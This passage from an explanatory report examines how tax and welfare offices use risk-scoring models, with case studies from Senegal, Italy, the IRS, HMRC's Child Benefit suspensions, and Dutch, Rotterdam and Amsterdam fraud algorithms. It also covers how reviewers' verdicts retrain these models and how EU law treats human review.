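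There is less direct evidence on loss of skill. Officials who mostly confirm a system's findings get little practice at working out a case from the beginning, and new staff may never learn how. The clearest measurement comes from medicine. After experienced doctors at four Polish centres got used to AI assistance in colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared results before and after, without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Welfare offices can lose skill much faster by dismissing the staff who have it. When Michigan's agency began to re-examine its fraud findings, it needed staff who could judge a claimant's intent from the evidence, work it had expected MiDAS to replace.

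## What happens to risk scores in tax offices

Tax inspectors routinely work out cases from the evidence. When an office selects a business's tax return, it usually audits the business, and the inspector gathers facts that were in neither the return nor the risk score. Byrnes, a law professor, therefore divides a tax audit into selection, investigation and decision. A benefit review can involve very little investigation. In the Dutch and Michigan cases, staff often had only an unanswered letter or questionnaire.

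Tax audits can involve much more, as they do in Senegal. For a desk audit, one inspector works from the firm's tax returns and any outside records. For a full audit, a team visits the firm and can keep requesting information for up to 12 months. The inspector then sends the firm a list of irregularities and penalties, and the firm has 30 days to respond before the inspector confirms or changes the findings. The firm can appeal to the finance minister or a court. Businesses often have an accountant or tax adviser to argue their case, whereas most benefit claimants respond on their own.

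An audit also produces a figure for the additional tax the inspector found. Tax offices can compare these amounts across selection methods, which makes them a better test of a risk model than a count of stopped benefits. The test is not fully independent, because the inspector who examines the case also determines the amount. In Senegal, a firm that does not respond to the findings is legally deemed to accept them.

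### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Until 2017, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. Researchers then worked with the tax administration to let an algorithm choose about half of them in the participating tax centres. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which inspectors and the algorithm each chose half of the full audits and equal shares of the desk audits. The researchers picked the remaining desk audits at random.

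The researchers set the algorithm's weights by judgement, so it was not self-learning. Its last version combined ten indicators. Four compared a firm's declarations with outside data, such as customs records implying a higher turnover than the firm had reported. The other six identified firms that differed from similar ones, for example by having an unusually low profit margin. The researchers wanted a formula that inspectors could understand, and they had few digitised audit results from which a model could learn. A machine-learning model they tried early on predicted past evasion about as accurately as the formula.

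Inspectors often did not carry out the audits that the algorithm chose. According to the current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), these audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors chose, and they detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The evasion estimate has changed considerably between versions. The 2022 paper, which used partial data, found no significant difference in the sums that inspectors demanded, and another version of the abstract put the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The inspectors' own choices probably did better, but it is unclear by how much.

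Inspectors specialised by sector or area and had experience of particular firms. The firms they chose declared on average 53% more turnover than those the algorithm chose. The algorithm treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk, which can lead it to select small firms with little tax to recover. It also depended on outside records, which existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results, the algorithm's choices were more likely than the inspectors' to uncover evasion where such records existed and less likely where they did not.

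However, the inspectors' superior knowledge may not explain the whole result. They could see which cases they had not chosen, because the researchers had marked them "New methods", and they had no pay or career incentive to work equally hard on these. An earlier abstract by Brockmeyer reports that observable differences between the cases could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The inspectors may have known something that was not in the data, or they may have preferred their own choices.

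Inspectors' reluctance can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. Suppose inspectors carried out 60% of the audits they selected themselves and 43% of those the algorithm selected. Even if both lists contained equally productive firms, the algorithm's list would bring in 28% less because fewer of its audits would be carried out. The 17-point gap is an actual figure, but the two percentages are illustrative. The random desk audits allow a cleaner comparison with the algorithm's choices, because both carried the "New methods" label and inspectors could not tell them apart.

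For some desk audits, again chosen at random, the researchers gave inspectors the firm's combined data or a list of its three main risk indicators. In the preliminary results, this made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly improve what they found. Telling inspectors why a firm looks risky may therefore make them less reluctant to audit it, even if it does not help them investigate.

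*Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) studied property tax in Dakar, where the tax administration was taking its first digital census of properties. The algorithm valued properties better than officials, who had limited knowledge of them. An inspector who has dealt with a firm for years is much better placed to judge it than an official who has to value an unfamiliar house.

### Replacing the least promising audits in Italy

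An Italian study reached a more favourable result for machine learning, but inspectors were not asked to follow the model. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used about 19 million tax returns filed by sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012, and the results of 257,701 audits. They trained one random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much evasion an audit would detect, and another to predict how much tax the agency would recover.

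Nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found. Battaglini and colleagues addressed this problem by using the fact that the Italian tax agency has five years to audit a return. They took the audits from the first three years, removed the 10% that the model ranked lowest, and replaced them with returns that the same office audited in the fourth or fifth year. The replacement returns had already been available to audit in the first three years, and their audit results were known.

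| Change to the early audits | Detected evasion | Recovered tax |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 10% ranked lowest | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Replace them with average later audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replace them with the later audits ranked highest | +39% | +29% |

The first row is the most secure result, because these audits found little regardless of what inspectors knew about the taxpayers. The 9% of audits that the model ranked lowest for recovered tax brought in less on average than the €1,700 an audit costs the agency, and four in five recovered nothing. The second row shows that using the model only to decide which audits to drop already brings a useful gain.

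The 39% figure depends more on the inspectors. The model chose its replacements from returns that inspectors eventually decided to audit, so the result does not show how well the model would do among the roughly 98% of returns that nobody audits. Inspectors may also have learned something new between the first and fourth years, perhaps from auditing a supplier. Battaglini and colleagues think the agency is unlikely to postpone promising audits deliberately, and they found that late audits had broadly similar results to early ones. This makes the comparison reasonable, but it does not rule out new information in individual cases.

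The simulation also assumes that inspectors would carry out the audits the model selects as thoroughly as those they select themselves, but inspectors in Senegal did not. It cannot show how taxpayers would react either. Certain kinds of business might start to evade more tax if they learned that the agency no longer audited them.

Detected evasion is also much larger than the tax the agency receives. The best replacement policy would raise detected evasion by €175 million a year but recovered tax by only €28 million. About 7% of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time. Battaglini and colleagues cautiously assume that these cases recover nothing, although some of the money may arrive later.

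Other countries have had mixed results from acting on a model's choices. According to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a model in one Indian state accurately identified firms that existed only to issue false invoices, but tax collections did not rise significantly. Auditors lacked the resources to follow up, and the model's target did not match what they could legally prove. In Paraguayan customs, by contrast, results suggest that an algorithm raised the share of inspections that found fraud from 18% to 73%. Customs officers can check a score unusually directly, by opening the shipment.

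### What the American models look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not observe taxpayers' race when it selects returns for audit, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* estimates that the agency audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race statistically. Most of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low incomes and can be paid out as a refund.

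The paper simulated other ways of selecting returns and found that the disparity depends heavily on what the model is designed to find. A model that maximised the underreported tax it detected would not lead the IRS to audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. Their audit rate tends to rise if the model instead minimises the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax bill as it was. It also tends to rise if the IRS concentrates on wrongly claimed refundable credits, or limits how many of the more complicated EITC returns it can select.

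The choice of target affects which returns a model selects for audit. In a hypothetical example, one return has an 80% chance of containing a $1,000 error, and another has a 30% chance of containing a $20,000 error. The expected amounts are $800 and $6,000, so a model that maximises detected tax picks the second return. A model that minimises the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that lead to no correction, picks the first. Raising a model's precision lowers this rate, so a tax office that only tries to raise precision can end up concentrating on small mistakes by people with low incomes.

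Human screening does not necessarily correct this. For many kinds of return, IRS examiners called classifiers read high-scoring returns before an audit begins. They can reject a return or mark items for the auditor to examine, which gives them a chance to correct the model. But the IRS selects EITC returns largely through automated rules and conducts most of those audits by letter, so human screening is weakest for the group in which most of the disparity arises. Classifiers, like the Dutch reviewers, also cannot see such a disparity because they read one file at a time.

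Official reviewers have found weaknesses in how the IRS oversees its models as a whole. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) concluded in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) that the agency could use audit results in its selection models and should evaluate the models' performance better. Audits produce measurable results, which is one of a tax office's main advantages, and the IRS was neglecting it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier found that the IRS had not fully documented the models that select its research audits, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*.

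GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, including 65 that were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects. The inventory was incomplete. GAO also found that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to support or develop its AI tools. Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff and plans to use more AI. A shortage of experienced auditors gives managers a reason to avoid complicated returns, one of the policies that widened the racial disparity in the simulations.

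### Child Benefit and the travel records

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) wrongly suspended Child Benefit for thousands of British families because travel records suggested they had left the country. HMRC used data matching, not a self-learning model. It sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which looked for people who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC then stopped the payments and asked the families to prove they lived in Britain.

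Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, so the Home Office relied mainly on information that passengers give before they travel. A person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The data covered only flights, so somebody who flew out and came home by ferry could appear to have stayed abroad. HMRC knew that travel data alone could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the claimant was still working in Britain.

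HMRC dropped this initial check for the first full rollout, which began in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), it did so because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC instead moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.

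| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |

By April 2026, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of the families whose payments it had suspended in the first rollout. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the number had reached about 14,400 by 27 July, compared with 9,300 ineligible claimants. The figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants in the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* excludes those cleared by the payroll check. These newer counts replace the more than 17,000 wrongly suspended families reported in The Detail's *HMRC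 child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

The travel data now went back five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and discovered only after the rollout had begun. This made HMRC more likely to suspect a family because of an absence that ended before their child was born. HMRC also had no check for people in Northern Ireland who flew out and returned through Ireland across the land border. Of the 826 claimants there who received an enquiry, 744 (90%) were eligible.

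Families then had trouble proving their case. Those flagged for travel to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a 14-page form with 73 questions. HMRC had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists. It asked for evidence that included return tickets, which a family that had cancelled its trip would not have.

HMRC said it had not used automated decision-making, because staff made each decision to suspend payments and later interpreted the evidence. But the staff who opened an enquiry did not have the payroll check that could have shown them a match was wrong, so they could have followed their guidance carefully and still stopped payments to someone with a job in Britain.

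No single senior official was responsible for the project. Staff agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the initial payroll check and lengthen the form, without formally assessing the risks. HMRC regarded the changes as internal, so it did not tell the cross-government board that reviewed the data sharing. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

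HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October, when telephone calls and representations from members of parliament increased. At the end of that month it stopped opening enquiries, brought back a simpler payroll check and let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone. By mid-November it had settled 76% of the cases that turned out to be eligible. It could not say how long, on average, families had waited for their money. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each.

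The missing payroll check accounts for only part of the harm. When the check was later run, it cleared 5,327 families, a little over a third of those wrongly suspended. Most of the others would probably have lost their payments under the pilot's rules too, because the pilot also suspended payments before making enquiries. HMRC had considered this justified because 61% of the pilot's enquiries found an ineligible claimant. But the pilot also left 1,411 eligible families without payments while they proved they were eligible, which HMRC had described in advance as a small administrative burden.

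The 9,300 ineligible cases are an imperfect measure of precision. HMRC ends payments when claimants do not respond, so some of these families may have been eligible. The number had already fallen from 9,600 in March as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider. Confirming eligibility by telephone presumably also let some ineligible claimants through.

When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it restored the initial payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland. Most importantly, it gave families at least a month to respond before suspending anything. By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding an ineligible claimant in almost half of the closed cases. That share may well rise, because in the first rollout HMRC settled most eligible cases sooner than ineligible ones.

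### Whether inspectors supervise scores better

Inspectors who conduct full audits probably supervise risk scores better than most benefit caseworkers do. This is an inference from how the two groups work, since no study has given both the same scores. An inspector can spend months collecting evidence that the model never had, and often faces an adviser who will contest a weak finding. Inspectors with experience of choosing audits can also use their own judgement instead of the model. The Senegalese inspectors did not defer to the algorithm, and the audits they chose themselves uncovered more evasion than the ones it selected.

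Because inspectors are independent, one who disagrees with a score can decide not to start the audit, and then nobody finds out whether the score was right. The Italian results suggest that inspectors also spend time on audits they could have skipped by using a model. For a tax office, inspectors who ignore accurate scores may be a bigger problem than inspectors who follow wrong ones, although a taxpayer under audit would rather have an inspector who is willing to conclude that nothing is wrong.

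These advantages come from the audit, and a tax office does not always conduct one. The Dutch benefits model ran within a tax administration, but its reviewers often decided cases on the basis of missing documents. American EITC audits by letter and the first Child Benefit rollout put people in much the same position. Allegheny County's call screeners, who are not tax inspectors, could correct scores because they had information of their own. In October 2025, HMRC gave its staff some information of this kind by letting them check payroll records and phone parents. Other benefit offices could do the same before they stop a payment.

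## How reviewers' decisions retrain the model

A reviewer who checks payroll records before stopping a payment protects the claimant. In an office with a self-learning model, the check also affects later claimants, because the office uses the reviewer's decision as an example when it retrains the model. Reviewers can therefore correct the model by checking carefully, even if they never see a risk score, or make it less accurate by checking carelessly.

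### From a verdict to a training label

When a reviewer closes a case, the case system records an outcome such as "approved", "reduced" or "stopped". Before retraining, analysts convert each outcome into a label, usually 1 for a wrong claim and 0 for a correct one. They pair each label with the indicator values the claim had when the model scored it. Retraining then fits the model's weights to these labels.

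This conversion discards the reason for a decision, so a benefit stopped over proven undeclared earnings and one stopped over an unanswered letter can both become a 1. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament in a letter that applications handled after selection by the benefits model served as new examples for it. The letter does not mention removing the cases in which the agency had wrongly cut a benefit over missing documents, or explain what happened to a label when a claimant objected successfully. If such labels stayed at 1, the model kept learning from decisions that the agency had withdrawn.

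Financial pressure can produce further false 1s. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them. Amnesty argues that this gave them a reason to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

### Outcomes the office never learns

An office gets a label only for claims that somebody reviewed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In the earlier example, the office reviews 1,000 of its 100,000 claims, so 99,000 have no label. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the common shortcut of training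 and testing the model on the labelled cases as though they were the whole population. In the example, 30% of the labelled claims would be wrong, compared with 5% of all claims.

A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found this problem in medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing, among other fields. Its form varies by field. Court records show whether a released defendant came back, regardless of the judge's opinion, but in a benefit office the label usually is the reviewer's opinion, so labels are missing for most claims and unreliable for the rest.

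In some fraud detection systems, operators never verify the flagged cases, while the truth about unflagged cases eventually comes out. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated such a system, starting with accurate labels, and found that unfairness between groups increased once wrong labels entered the training data. The result does not apply directly to a benefit office, which investigates flagged cases and does not learn the truth about the rest, but it shows that label errors in one part of the data can be enough to make a model less fair.

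Statisticians can correct for unrepresentative samples, for example by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that these methods often fail with selective labels, even when the data contain everything that influenced the selection. One reason is that an office that has never reviewed a certain kind of claim has no examples of it to weight. They propose using experts' judgement in place of the missing outcomes where reviewers reliably agree about a kind of case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested such an approach in simulations where outcomes were visible only if a human had chosen to look into a case. Models that depended on those outcomes got worse, and combining the outcomes with experts' judgement gave the best results except in one type of situation. But reviewers can also agree because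 they share a prejudice or follow the same harsh rule, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose a benefit office has two equally large groups of claimants, A and B. In both, 10% of reviewed claims are truly wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of these. Reviewers also wrongly confirm 5% of the correct claims in group A and 20% of those in group B, perhaps because people in group B have more trouble supplying documents. The recorded error rates are

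group A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

group B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 27%

The retrained model learns to rate group B as twice as risky. It can do this without an indicator for the group, because income, address or type of contract can carry the same information. Two thirds of the claims labelled "wrong" in group B were correct.

Now suppose the office had divided 1,000 reviews equally and, after retraining, divides them in proportion to the estimated risk.

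| Per 1,000 reviews | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of group A | 500 | 333 |
| Reviews of group B | 500 | 667 |
| Wrong claims caught | 90 | 90 |
| Correct claimants penalised | 113 | 135 |
| All penalties | 203 | 225 |

The office catches no more wrong claims than before, yet the share of reviews that end in a penalty rises from 20% to almost 23%. A manager who sees only that share will conclude that retraining worked. If the office reviewed only the highest scores and the claims differed only by group, all 1,000 reviews would go to group B, the share would reach 27%, and group A would produce no new labels.

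Ordinary testing does not reveal the mistake. Analysts usually set aside some labelled cases and check the model's predictions against them. Here the model predicts 27% for group B, and 27% of the group's set-aside cases carry the label "wrong", so the model looks calibrated.

This bias persists but does not yet grow. As long as the reviewers behave the same way, the recorded rates stay at 13.5% and 27%, however many people they see from each group. The gap can widen in at least two ways. One depends on how analysts code unreviewed claims. If they label all of them as correct, the model learns from the number of penalties in each group instead of the rate per review. The second round in the table has 45 penalties in group A and 180 in group B, so group B now looks four times as risky. If the next 1,000 reviews are divided in that proportion, group B will look eight times as risky.

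Reviewers can also defer to the model. Suppose they see the scores, or notice that most of their files now come from group B, and become more suspicious of that group. If their false confirmation rate for group B rises from 20% to 30%, the recorded error rate rises to 36%. The model had predicted 27%, so its estimate for group B appears justified and even a little low. The next version raises the scores again, although the share of group B's claims that are wrong is still 10%.

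Retraining can also help claimants. If reviewers wrongly confirmed the model's flags on only 5% of correct claims in both groups, a model that initially overestimated group B's risk would be retrained on many correct claims from that group, and its estimate would fall. Retraining can therefore correct or entrench the model's mistake, depending on how readily reviewers clear the people it wrongly flags.

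### The dispute over the Dutch nationality indicator

Amnesty International and the Dutch finance ministry disagree about what happened in the Dutch benefits model. Amnesty's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which a self-learning mechanism reproduced flaws in the design and the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

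According to the ministry, the agency included the nationality indicator in 2013 partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from people who were not Dutch. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year. After hearing the agency's explanation, the deputy ombudsman replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The ministry says the indicator then lost influence because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. The ministry suggests that help in other languages may have made it easier to apply correctly. Its account of the examples fed to the model also mentions randomly selected applications that the agency had reviewed over the years. The agency dropped the indicator from both models in 2018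 and 2019.

Amnesty's evidence shows that the agency selected people partly by nationality and trained the model on reviewers' verdicts. *Xenophobic Machines* says the discrimination lay in the extra checks that non-Dutch applicants faced, and expressly does not accuse reviewers of discriminatory intent. This charge does not depend on a feedback loop, in which reviewers' verdicts would have maintained or increased the weight the model gave to nationality. Amnesty gives good reasons to fear such a loop but does not measure it.

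The ministry's account, if accurate, is good evidence against a runaway loop in this one indicator, because such a loop would have increased its weight. It doesn't show that the model stopped disadvantaging foreigners. An indicator's weight measures what it adds to the other indicators, so it can shrink because a related one, such as the age of the citizen service number, now supplies the same information. The random cases help with missing labels, but if staff judged them under the same strict rules, a reply that never arrived could still produce a false 1. In the example above, a random sample would also record error rates of 13.5% and 27%. The letter doesn't give the number of random cases either.

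Even by the ministry's account, the correction took more than five years and burdened people without Dutch nationality, because the agency had to review their correct applications before the model could learn from them. An investigator could tell whether reviewers' mistakes had delayed the correction from the indicator's weight in each version of the model, the random sample's results by nationality and a fresh assessment of some of those files.

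When the agency began work on a replacement in 2020, its developers considered it undesirable to reuse the old examples. Staff instead chose indicators from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and the replacement had no variable weights or learned cut-offs. The agency tested it on 500 rent benefit applications. This design removes the loop but not the risk of prejudice, since the officials who wrote the student-finance agency's risk profile had also relied on their own ideas about who cheats.

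### Rotterdam's training data

Outsiders have rarely been able to inspect the data used to train a welfare model. Rotterdam, however, released its model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and accidentally disclosed training data in the source code of some charts. The city had built the model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, investigating on average the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the government was asked in 2021 whether the algorithm was self-learning. It relayed the city's reply that the algorithm estimates the risk of fraud and does not detect fraud. However, the training labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", and "yes" included unintentional violations.

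About half the people in the training data had the label "yes", compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had combined cases from random checks, investigations of particular themes, and the model's own selections. Lighthouse Reports points out that such a mixture can create false patterns even if every investigator is fair. Suppose targeted investigations find violations in 60% of cases and random checks in 20%, with no difference between women and men in either. If most women in the data came from targeted investigations and most men from random checks, the model would learn to rate women as riskier.

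The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important of the 315 variables, and being young raised the score. Selecting more young people could in principle have supplied the missing examples, but only after each of them had gone through an investigation.

Lighthouse Reports changed one characteristic at a time, or several together, and recalculated the scores. Recipients with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as those with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man. Because the city withheld the labels, Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the flags were wrong or compare error rates between groups.

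Rotterdam retrained the model every year and fed its selections back into the data, so a feedback loop was possible. Nobody has published the scores from successive versions that would show whether one developed. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the suspicion of migrant mothers originated in Dutch welfare policy long before the algorithm. The model also used caseworkers' subjective assessments as inputs, including remarks on appearance, so a caseworker's prejudice could affect a recipient's score directly as well as through the labels.

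In its own evaluation, Rotterdam found the model 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a violation, that share would have been about 32% with the model and 21% with random selection. The city changed the selection of variables four times, could not eliminate the bias it had found, and suspended the model in 2021.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications need investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed several versions with the city's cooperation. The model used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. Its method lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. An employee would still check the applications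 it picked, according to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the national algorithm register.

The labels came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of people. The city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

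The caseworkers' own errors went in the opposite direction, mainly affecting women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied them. Selective labels may explain the reversal. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. A model trained only on investigated cases would then learn to rate Dutch applicants as low-risk. No published analysis tests this explanation, but it shows how a model can reverse a human bias while learning from it.

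The city corrected the model by reweighting its training examples. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases labelled as fine. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

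In the live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will flag too many people unless the office raises the cut-off, which explains the excess flags, but the reversal of the earlier bias is harder to explain.

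The city's evaluation was more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal platform, the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also reviewed the applications the model assessed. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, while Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished article based on the same investigation, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If there was no parallel review, any claim that the model outperformed the caseworkers is based on comparing different applications from different periods.

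Calling the bias result "inconclusive" is probably fair. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, or 120 people. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 146 of them. A gap of this size could still be due to chance.

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Its manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. A council of welfare recipients and their representatives had advised against the whole experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam then went back to caseworkers whose selections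 its own analysis had found biased. Their mistakes still affect applicants, although they no longer train a model.

### Supervising a model that changes

Smart Check was new to everyone who worked with it, but in an office that has used a model for years, reviewers who see its scores or reasons learn when it tends to be wrong. Suppose they find that flags for shared addresses are mostly false alarms caused by student houses, and start clearing them quickly. The office retrains the model on those decisions, and the new version flags a shared address only when the declared rents do not add up. These flags are now usually right, but the reviewers still clear them out of habit. Those decisions become 0s in the training data, and the next version may drop a useful indicator.

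Reviewers who do not see the score have no such habits about it, but retraining still changes which files they receive. An official used to finding errors in 30% of files may keep expecting that rate after the true share has fallen to 15%. A single reviewer also has almost no influence on the next version of the model, because one correct decision among thousands of examples barely changes the weights, and the reviewer never learns whether it had any effect.

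Retraining also makes any earlier approval out of date. Lighthouse Reports tested the version that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021 and cautions that earlier versions could have given different results, since only 70% of the variables had stayed the same since 2017–2018. British officials have the same problem with the advances model. Their fairness assessment led to a promise to retrain it, and once it is retrained, the published ratios describe a version no longer in use. A claimant who appeals months after being flagged may also find that nobody can reproduce the score.

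Amnesty concludes in *Xenophobic Machines* that governments should ban self-learning algorithms at the point of deployment for decisions with legal effects or a major impact on people. It argues that government action has to be verifiable and predictable, but that eventually nobody may understand how such a system reaches a result. This argument is strongest against models that update themselves continuously. A model that analysts retrain once a year and leave unchanged in between can be examined like any other, provided someone does so every year.

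### Breaking the loop, and what it costs

Random control samples supply labels for people the model would not have flagged. If the office with 1,000 reviews used 100 of them for randomly chosen claims, about 5 of those claims would be wrong, compared with about 30 of the flagged claims they replaced. The office would also review about 95 people with correct claims for the sake of measurement. After a year of monthly samples, it would know the recorded error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, but much less precisely for small groups.

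Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects to treating random samples as the truth. It argues that random selection removes the bias in who gets checked but leaves the social inequalities that affect both how people behave and how officials record it. The two-group example supports part of this objection, since a random sample reproduces the reviewers' mistakes. Random samples can still expose bad criteria. When the organisation Algorithm Audit tested the student-finance agency's risk profile, it found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Distance from the parents' home had predictive value, but Algorithm Audit rejected it too because it is closely linked to migration background. Amnesty accepts random selection as a replacement for profiling, which would end the loop but find far fewer errors per review.

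Independent relabelling addresses the mistakes that random sampling does not correct. A second official reassesses a sample of closed cases without knowing the first verdict. If the office relabelled 100 penalties from each group in the example, it would expect to find about 33 correct claims in group A and 67 in group B. At 40 minutes per case, this would take about 133 hours, or roughly a month of one official's time. The second official must be able to contact the claimant, because rereading a file does not supply a missing document. The office would also have to relabel approvals to find the wrong claims that reviewers cleared. It could give unanswered letters a separate code and leave them out of training, but this would also remove fraudsters who chose not to reply from the training data.

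When an office freezes a version of the model, it leaves that version unchanged for a set period and keeps a copy with the data needed to reproduce its scores. This gives reviewers time to learn the version's weaknesses and lets claimants challenge the version that flagged them. However, the model goes out of date as rents, rules and methods of fraud change, and the office stores personal data for longer.

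Each update then needs validation on recent cases not used in training, with independently checked labels and separate results for each group. Testing on old cases is not enough, because Amsterdam's correction worked on the test data and failed on live applications. At the illustrative Amsterdam rates, an office would need about 4,000 applications to have a good chance of distinguishing a 22% difference between women and men from random variation. At the pilot's pace, collecting them would have taken between seven months and a year, so an office that retrains annually might not know whether a version is fair until most of its time in use has passed.

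## When the law counts human review as real

In the European Union, a benefit or tax office needs much less legal authority to use a risk model when a person, rather than the computer, makes the decisions. The same model can therefore be lawful where reviewers examine flagged claims but unlawful where they only sign them off. Courts and regulators have worked out what counts as real review largely in disputes about credit scores, taxi apps and job centres.

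### The prohibition in Article 22

The main rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, prohibits an organisation from subjecting someone to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The prohibition applies whether or not the person objects.

An office can dispute each part of this test. A refused claim or a tax assessment has a legal effect, because it changes what the person receives or owes. A flag changes neither, so the office can argue that flagging somebody is not a decision, or that its effects are too small to count. It can also argue that the outcome was not "solely" automated because a reviewer looked at the claim. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the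 reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

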